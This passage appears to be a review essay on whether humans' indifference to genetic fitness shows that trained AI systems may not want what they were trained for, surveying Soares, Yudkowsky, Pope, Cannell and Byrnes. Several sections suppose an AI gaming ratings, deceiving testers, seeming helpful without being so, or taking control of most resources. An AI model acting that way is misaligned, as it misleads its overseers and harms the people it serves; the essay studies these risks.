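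Pope replied that these concepts are related to IGF but differ from it, and that the difference affects whether people will do things like donating as much sperm as possible. He added that people are more likely to value the concepts their ancestors had than to value IGF, and that this is no coincidence. His reply seems right about IGF, but it concedes a lot, because if selection could make people value a multitude of descendants, they could have a terminal value very close to fitness. Whether such a person would donate sperm depends on what they mean by descendants. Abraham, for example, probably wouldn't have been satisfied with thousands of strangers who had never heard of him.

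Payor's objection also suggests that the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. Our ancestors could count grandchildren, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than the pleasure of eating or sex. If the missing concept were the only obstacle, we should expect most people to want as many grandchildren as possible above everything else. They don't, so the other parts of Pope's account must matter too: genes can't easily locate the idea of a grandchild in a brain, and grandchildren arrive too late for the brain to learn much from them.

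### Rewards came first, and thinking is expensive

*Thou Art Godshatter* offers a historical explanation that would hold even if genes could specify the idea of a grandchild. For millions of years before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards for things like eating, nesting and helping siblings. These had some connection with later reproduction, and they came soon enough after an action for the animal to learn from them. When our ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that reasoning to get the rewards they already wanted. This took a fairly small change to the brain, whereas building a fitness maximiser would have meant replacing the whole system of rewards with explicit knowledge of what leads to reproduction.

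A human engineer might do that, as Yudkowsky says, because she can redesign many parts at once and test the result afterwards. Natural selection has to work through small changes, none of which can do much harm. An early human with half of the new system would have had a weaker taste for fat without reliably knowing why fat mattered, and would have left fewer children than the neighbours.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that pursuing a proxy is the best way for a computer running on 20 watts to achieve high fitness on average, and that an agent that tried to calculate how everything would affect its fitness would fail miserably. Twenty watts comes to about 400 kilocalories a day, a fifth of what many people eat. A brain that used twice as much would need another 400 every day, even in a famine. TekhneMakre similarly suggested under So8res's post that selection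 will favour organisms that reach fit behaviour with as little thinking as possible.

This explains very well why people don't calculate their fitness before each meal but, as with sperm banks, it explains less well why they don't do so for large decisions. A brain could keep its taste for fruit and its fear of heights, and consult a goal of having more descendants only a few times a year, for decisions such as whom to marry or whether to move. That would use little energy. Explaining why we lack even this occasional interest therefore seems to require Pope's or Yudkowsky's argument as well as Cannell's.

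The explanations also lead to different expectations about the future. Yudkowsky says that a billion more years of natural selection might produce true fitness maximisers, and mentions the aliens of Niven and Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, who have become obsessed with outbreeding one another. If Cannell is right, selection will keep favouring proxies as long as thinking takes a lot of resources. Pope's point about concepts no longer applies in the same way, since anyone can now learn what IGF is. Rewards that lead people to value it could change their behaviour, and selection could act on the change.

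### Could selection install the goal now?

Before reliable contraception, a strong sex drive usually led to children whether or not people wanted them. In a comment on So8res's post, Tekofsky argued that contraception has changed this. In a few generations, she wrote, the only people alive will be descendants of those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive, so selection will act directly on the desire for children. Another commenter, tailcalled, expected humans to eventually pursue IGF directly if nothing else intervened. TekhneMakre thought that selection might already be making people pursue it more deliberately.

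Their argument requires that people differ genetically in how much they want children, and some evidence suggests they do. Rodgers and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior Genetic Modeling of Human Fertility*, studied Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959. If identical twins resemble each other more than non-identical twins do, genes are a likely reason. The researchers found a moderate genetic influence on number of children, and a stronger one on the age at which people first tried to have a child, especially among women. The age at first attempt is a better sign of wanting children than a birth is, because it doesn't depend on fertility or accidental pregnancies.

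Twin studies often attribute 25% to 40% of the variation in number of children to genes, but estimates from DNA are lower. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) compared the DNA of 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in number of children (standard error 5 percentage points) and about 15% of the variation in age at first birth.

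A rough calculation shows how fast selection could work at these rates. Suppose that people have 2 children on average, with a variance of 2. Large families contribute more members to the next generation, so the average child comes from a family with 3 children, one more than the average family has. If 10% of the variation in family size is genetic, the next generation's average rises by about a tenth of that difference, from 2 to 2.1. At this pace, it would take ten generations, or nearly 300 years, to add one child per family. If 40% of the variation is genetic, it would take two or three generations.

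Tekofsky's "few generations" is therefore possible only with the higher estimates, and only if conditions stay the same, which she said they won't. The global birth rate has more than halved in roughly two generations, a change far larger than the calculation gives and in the opposite direction. Selection may also favour different genes in different times and places, so a gene that led to larger families among women born in 1920 may have little effect on the size of their granddaughters' families. *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations* (Tropf et al., 2017) found that up to 75% of the genetic influence on number of children within populations disappeared in analyses across populations and periods.

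The figures also measure births, which genes can affect without affecting what anyone wants. Mathieson and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success*, found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness. Some are involved in the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or menopause. Genes that made people careless with contraception would also spread. So the evidence for a genetic influence on family size is stronger than the evidence for a genetic influence on wanting a family, and none of it bears on whether anyone wants IGF.

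Even if selection strengthens the wish for children, the result will be another proxy as long as nearly all children carry their parents' genes. A woman who longs for a baby and a woman who longs to pass on her genes will usually have the same number of genetic children, so selection can't favour one over the other. That would change if donated eggs and sperm became common. A woman who only wanted a baby might then use a donor, but one who wanted to pass on her genes would refuse, and would leave more copies of any genes that contributed to her refusal. The Belgian patients who wanted only a genetic child would have this kind of advantage, though few people now face the choice.

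People could also pass on the goal by teaching it. Tailcalled suggested that the best thing parents could do for their IGF was probably to convince their children to pursue it too. Teaching can work much faster than selection on genes. The North American Amish population doubles about every twenty years because families are large and most children stay in the faith. A community that taught its children to value IGF itself, rather than a duty to God, would be new, and it would have to keep them from asking why they should value it.

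### Choosing the goal

An adult can also try to adopt the goal, and the new value can be terminal whether or not the change is a good one. Alex Flint remarked that people who believe they pursue one thing partly become people who do, though he thinks nobody gets anywhere near all the way. He admires our ability to change what we value, and considers it one of the highest forms of virtue when we use it for something truly worth protecting. But the same ability can turn a means into an end without our deciding that it should, which he thinks generally goes badly. In the same exchange, Ben Pace was more favourable to people who care about something strongly enough to change who they are.

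A LessWrong user who posted the question *What's the goal in life?* seriously considered adopting IGF. He loved both his work and his family, found that his values conflicted, and wanted a small, consistent set of terminal values to decide between them. He thought IGF might be a reasonable replacement. He estimated that he could freely redirect about 80% of his after-tax income, all of his wealth and perhaps twelve hours a day, so a new goal could have changed his life a great deal. One reply told him that evolution was not his friend. Another said that people don't really get to choose their terminal values, and that if he did adopt this one, he would spend all his time donating sperm.

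After reading a textbook on inclusive fitness, he decided against maximising IGF in the short term, partly because doing so could involve crimes that would put him in prison. He much preferred the idea of maximising it over a billion years, which would probably mean advancing science and technology and spreading humanity through the universe. He said he would be happy to support that anyway.

His reasoning suggests he hadn't adopted the goal. He compared two versions of IGF and preferred the one that fit what he already approved of, so he was still deciding by his existing values. He also seems to have wanted IGF mainly as a means, since he hoped it would give him a clear way to decide between work and family. If he found a clear way to decide that had nothing to do with his genes, he would probably drop IGF.

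*Becoming a gene machine* starts from a stronger conviction. It recounts beginning Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and concluding that one is simply a machine built to preserve one's genes, and it asks how a person who fully accepted this would change. It suggests that they might feel more empathy for animals, take better care of themselves because they have only one life, feel closer to other people, or look down on those who hadn't accepted it. It doesn't suggest that they would have more children. Someone can believe that a process built them to spread their genes and still not want to, just as a man whose parents had him to inherit the farm may not want to be a farmer.

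The gears to ascension went furthest, telling Soares that his post had convinced them they must cooperate with IGF and suggesting that he become an IGF optimiser too, at least a little. Flint asked whether they were optimising for genes or for memes, meaning ideas and habits that spread from person to person, since he didn't think anyone could coherently do both. They answered that it was probably memes, but they couldn't see a coherent way to separate the two. Someone who would accept the spread of their ideas as a substitute for the spread of their genes doesn't value IGF for its own sake, even if they sincerely call themselves an IGF optimiser.

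## What the human case is used to argue about AI

Most people don't try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), although natural selection favoured fitness in their ancestors for millions of years. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky treat this as a warning about AI. Developers train an AI system by setting a task for a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They score the result and change the weights slightly, usually by gradient descent, so that the score would have been higher. They repeat this a huge number of times, without writing down the system's goals line by line. The worry is that a system could score very well without wanting what its developers scored it for.

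### From fitness to training

In 2022 Soares gave a version of the argument that we can set out in five steps:

1. In every generation, natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' IGF.
2. The people it produced mostly want other things. When they came to understand reproduction, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms.
3. So a process can select a mind for one thing and produce a mind that wants another.
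4. Training also selects a mind for something, such as giving helpful answers.
5. So an AI trained for some goal may not want that goal.

The human part of this argument is easy to defend because it requires only that the maximiser claim be false of most people. Small families and the shortage of sperm donors are strong evidence that it is. This part of the argument holds whether people give their genes a little weight or none. Stronger conclusions about AI require more than the falsity of the maximiser claim.

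| Conclusion about AI | What it needs from the human case |
|---|---|
| An AI trained for X may want other things besides X | The maximiser claim is false of some people |
| An AI trained for X may not value X at all | The proxies-only claim is true of some people |
| A powerful AI trained for X would bring about very little X | A prediction about what people will do to their genes when they have more power, which none of the three claims supplies |

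The evidence for the proxies-only claim is weaker than the evidence against the maximiser claim.

Soares also expects what he calls a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. He again compares AI to people, whose abilities took them to the Moon without making them care more about genetic fitness.

### If AIs valued goodness as we value fitness

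Soares argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way our values include IGF. Others find the human case reassuring. Many people love and want children, so they think an AI that cared about goodness in a similar way, alongside some odd goals of its own, might be good enough. Soares regards his claim as more controversial than the claim that people aren't fitness maximisers, and asks people to argue about the two separately.

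The implications of his claim depend on how our values "include" IGF. If we value only proxies for IGF, the corresponding AI would value things that went along with goodness during training, such as users' thanks, and might find a way to get thanks without helping anyone. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AIs will invent things that relate to friendliness the way birth control relates to genetic fitness.

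Now suppose the partial-value claim is true, so the AI gives real goodness some weight. Suppose also that it controls 100 billion galaxies and values each one it uses for its own projects at 1. If it values each galaxy full of flourishing people at 0.5, it will give people none, because it values every galaxy more when using it for its own projects. But if it values n such galaxies at 20 × log10(1 + n) in total, the eighth adds about 1.02 and the ninth about 0.92, so it will give people eight. Eight galaxies is far more than humanity has ever used, but less than a ten-billionth of what the AI controls.

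Whether such a future is "particularly good" depends on whether we compare it with the present or with what was possible. A similar disagreement came up in the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. One participant guessed that even if AI goes well, the future will contain about 1% of what would be best by the standard of fitness, and would call that a failure. Jacob Cannell, who wrote the post, would not call it a failure, because the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares predict is extinction, not a future that falls far short of the maximum.

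The eight galaxies also depend on the AI caring about what we would call flourishing. The supplement says a few AIs might care about people a little and keep some of us on a small preserve, but it calls relying on this a very bad plan and predicts a far worse outcome.

Another hopeful reply Soares mentions is that pressures similar to those that may have made our ancestors kind and honest might do the same for an AI. It will have a mind of limited size, and will live among other intelligent beings who treat it better if they can trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another time. Evidence about sperm banks and family size has no bearing on this reply.

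### Cannell and TekhneMakre on humanity's success

Cannell draws the opposite lesson from human history. He scores our species by counting copies of the genes that make us human, and puts that score more than ten thousand times above that of a typical great ape species. The figure is reasonable, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell's 2023 dialogue with TekhneMakre, uses these numbers in an argument about values. Cannell argues that people have been reshaping the world to suit what their brains want for about 10,000 years, and that copies of human genes have multiplied enormously as a result. So however far the brain's aims differ from fitness, he concludes, the difference can't have done much damage. He doesn't see the many individuals who leave no children as a problem for this argument,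 because in many species only a small fraction reproduce, and selection works only if some fail to.

TekhneMakre replied that selection among individuals built the human brain, so the size of the species is the wrong measure (he used genes A and B to illustrate how the two can diverge). He attributed the size of the human population instead to technology, which people develop for their own purposes and which gives them power. For now, that power leads to more people. He said that to find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they aren't pursuing power as a means to something else.

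Cannell objected that calling the success temporary assumes disaster is coming, and argued that a forecast can't be evidence for the theory that generated it. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated aims, such as his own hope of ending the increase in DNA copies, are already evidence.

Suppose an employee hasn't missed a day of work in twenty years, but tells everyone he will resign once he has paid off his mortgage. His employer would be unwise to infer from his attendance that he loves the job. What he said is evidence about his motives even if we don't assume he will resign. But stated aims tell us little about humanity as a whole here, because most people have never expressed a wish to be rid of DNA.

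A commenter on Cannell's post suggested another reason why human success might not carry over to AI. Natural selection still acts on humans, so groups that lose interest in children shrink and groups that want them take their place. Nothing comparable would automatically correct an AI that had lost interest in ethics. Cannell replied that ideas in AI research compete too, and that the people choosing among them have values shaped by thousands of years of culture. That competition would help only if those people noticed the fault while they could still replace the system.

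Cannell's optimism also depends on his expectation that there will be many AIs, whose separate faults would partly cancel out, as the faults of individual people do. If a single AI took over, he says, it would be like one medieval person gaining magical powers and remaking the world. He puts the probability that the world this person made would still do reasonably well by IGF at between 50% and 90%, and accepts that this leaves a high risk. The faults would also cancel out only if they differed between AIs, and a million copies of one model would share the same faults.

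### What TekhneMakre conceded

TekhneMakre had been willing to say that humans are misaligned with evolution, but during the dialogue he came to think that this makes little sense, because evolution has no utility function. It doesn't rank long-run futures or plan for them. Similarly, a program that searches for fast chip layouts will end up with an unusually fast chip without having any preferences about the rest of the world. Cannell still held that evolution is an optimiser and that fitness is the direction in which it optimises.

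TekhneMakre then gave names to two relations that the word "misaligned" runs together:

- Selection-misalignment: a process selects strongly for X and produces an agent that pursues something else.
- Values-misalignment: an agent makes another agent, which goes on to trample its maker's goals.

Evolution never had any goals, so people can't be values-misaligned with it, but they are selection-misaligned with it because they want something other than what it selects for. TekhneMakre thinks the warning about AI still holds, since the argument requires only a process that selects for one thing and an agent that wants another.

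But the correction also limits what the human case can show. Suppose developers want an AI that helps its users, and they train it on ratings from testers. If the AI wants to help and doesn't care about ratings, it is selection-misaligned, but it has the goal its developers wanted. If it instead wants high ratings above all else, it is not selection-misaligned, yet it might deceive the testers to get them. So evidence that minds often don't want what a process selected them for is not evidence that they will act against their makers' goals, unless we also know what they want instead.

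### Four claims about learning and reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, tried to find out what the two sides actually disagreed about. Under Cannell's post, he set out four claims about a learning process that rewards X:

1. The trained system will not necessarily want X.
2. The trained system cannot possibly want X.
3. If nobody takes particular care to prevent it, the probability that the system fails catastrophically to achieve X at all is ___.
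4. If the system ends up wanting Y, which differs from X but is closely related to it, it will still do lots of X.

Byrnes thinks almost everyone agrees that a system can want X but needn't. He uses people as an example of both, since many who understand IGF ignore it, while somebody somewhere almost certainly wants to maximise theirs. Cannell's reservation was that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin explicitly wanted reproductive fitness, and that it would be pedantic to require him to know a concept from 1964. But the success of one's children and kin is at most closely related to IGF, so Byrnes went on to ask whether wanting some Y closely related to X is close enough.

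The real dispute is about the blank. As Byrnes understood him, Soares would fill it with something like 90%. Byrnes guessed 50% for the kind of learning system he expected developers to build, and refused to give any figure for learning processes in general because they differ too much. (Both thought that the overall probability of disaster was higher, for other reasons.)

The human case is little help in choosing between such figures. One example can show that something is possible, but not whether it happens 5% or 95% of the time, and natural selection has produced only one species that understands IGF. It also isn't clear that this example counts as a failure. Byrnes agrees with Cannell that people today are doing much better than failing catastrophically at IGF, but thinks it is too early to tell how they will do in the future.

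Byrnes says that some pairs of X and a closely related Y might turn out well, but many would fail spectacularly. A more powerful system has more options, including new technology, which give it more ways to get Y without X. He would count people replacing their DNA with something better as one such failure.

### Is training an AI like evolving a brain?

Pope thinks we shouldn't draw conclusions about AI values from evolution at all. Natural selection can affect a person's values only through the genes that set up the brain's learning, whereas AI training directly adjusts the weights, which must contain any values the AI has. A developer who sees an AI behave badly can therefore change the weights that cause the behavior.

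Pope also rejects the idea that people are minds trained on the savanna and then moved to cities. A child born today learns from modern surroundings from the start. She and her distant ancestor are two minds of the same design that learned from different experiences, so the difference between them isn't an example of one mind's values failing to carry over to a new environment.

Quintin Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because insane clowns run it and fit landmines as hubcaps. He argues that carmakers that don't use landmines can learn nothing from the explosions. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a standard this strict would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misunderstood him, and that he was objecting to two uses of evolution: as evidence that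 AI will make a sudden leap like ours, and as a guide to other aspects of AI once that argument has failed.

The carmakers would do best to find out why the cars exploded and check whether their own cars share the cause. Pope suggests several causes for people's lack of interest in IGF, including late rewards and a missing concept. AI differs on both points, which favours Pope, since its feedback can arrive within seconds and its training text is full of human values.

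James Payor objects that our ancestors did have a concept of many descendants. If that concept didn't make most people want descendants above everything else, training an AI on a great deal of text about kindness may not make it want to be kind. But Payor's objection doesn't affect the rest of Pope's argument, because developers can reward kind behaviour directly.

One cause does seem to carry over to AI. Just as selection couldn't favour a wish for genetic descendants over a wish for babies, training can't favour an AI that wants to help over one that wants to appear helpful if the testers can't tell their answers apart. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. That is sound, but it requires testers to recognise bad actions. A commenter on the post added that it also assumes developers are trying to make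 their AI good.

Pope considers a person's learning within one lifetime a more informative comparison, though he doesn't think it tells us very much. Even within a lifetime, people don't come to want everything that would reward them. Byrnes, for example, doesn't want to take cocaine, though he would find it intensely rewarding. The LessWrong exchange *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* distinguishes the gap between what people value and what would maximise their rewards from the gap between what they value and what would maximise their IGF. What an AI values could likewise differ from what scores well in training or from what its makers intended. One participant expected the gap between an AI's values and its makers' intentions to be much smaller than the one between people's values and IGF.

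### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes accepts Pope's view that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he doesn't think this removes the worry. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who lives 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high IGF. She can't give them that goal directly, so she gives them a way of learning and a set of drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and leaves. When she comes back in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them.

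Unlike evolution, Ev has intentions, so we can ask whether her creations turned out as she expected. Byrnes thinks she would be astonished. People still have the same drives, but they have invented so many new options that those drives now lead to very different behaviour. He expects AI developers to be similarly surprised if their systems keep discovering new ideas and technology by themselves. He doesn't claim that the surprises must be bad. For example, whether Ev would mind people replacing their DNA depends on what she wanted, which we can decide however we like because she is fictional.

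An obvious objection is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI system before releasing it, watch it while it works and correct it when it discovers something new. Byrnes takes this objection seriously but doubts that tests before release can give much confidence about a mind that keeps learning.

Byrnes also reports the optimists' best argument, which he finds in Pope and Beren Millidge. It is that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is already firmly against making one. An AI could learn such opinions from people and apply them to things nobody can do yet. The argument works if the AI holds those opinions as its own. Byrnes is unsure whether they would last through repeated changes in how the AI understands the world, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

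### Responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter argues against the natural thought that if we keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way, we will end up with friendly AIs.

The book also uses a non-human example, the peacock's tail, in a passage quoted by Understanding AI's sceptical review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. According to the book, the tail makes it harder to escape predators and probably began with a chance preference among early peahens. If evolution ran again in similar circumstances, the book says, "you'd get a wildly different result". This claim is about how hard it is to predict what selection will produce, and it would hold even if the proxies-only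 claim were false of every human being.

Robin Hanson's response, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), puts the premise in general terms, as the claim that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. That premise also covers our descendants, who will live with technology we can't imagine, so anyone who fears AI on these grounds needs to explain why they don't fear their great-grandchildren too. A fair answer is that great-grandchildren, unlike an AI, will start with brains and drives much like ours. But that answer appeals to how the minds are built, which is where Pope wanted the discussion to begin.

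Another reply to the book, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to selective breeding. A breeder has a purpose, can see when the animals are turning out wrong, and can change which of them reproduce. Nobody intervened as the peacock's long tail evolved, but a breeder who wanted short tails could have produced them within a few generations.

The comparison with animal breeding is fairer to AI developers, and more hopeful, but breeding doesn't guarantee that the animal wants what the breeder wants. Shepherds bred border collies to move sheep where they were needed. A collie without sheep will often try to round up children or chase cars, which suggests that it likes herding and doesn't care where the sheep end up. This difference between the collie's aim and the shepherd's is hard to see when they are working a flock together.

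In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one side makes the simplest argument against the book, which is that in practice we train AIs for X and get X. The same difficulty affects this argument. Developers have mostly observed behaviour in conditions fairly close to those of training. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect good behaviour there too, just as they would expect people with a taste for sugar and sex to have left plenty of descendants before anyone invented sweeteners and the pill. To tell the two views apart, we would have to watch what an AI does when it finds an easier way to get whatever it wants, one that its developers have not already trained it to refuse.
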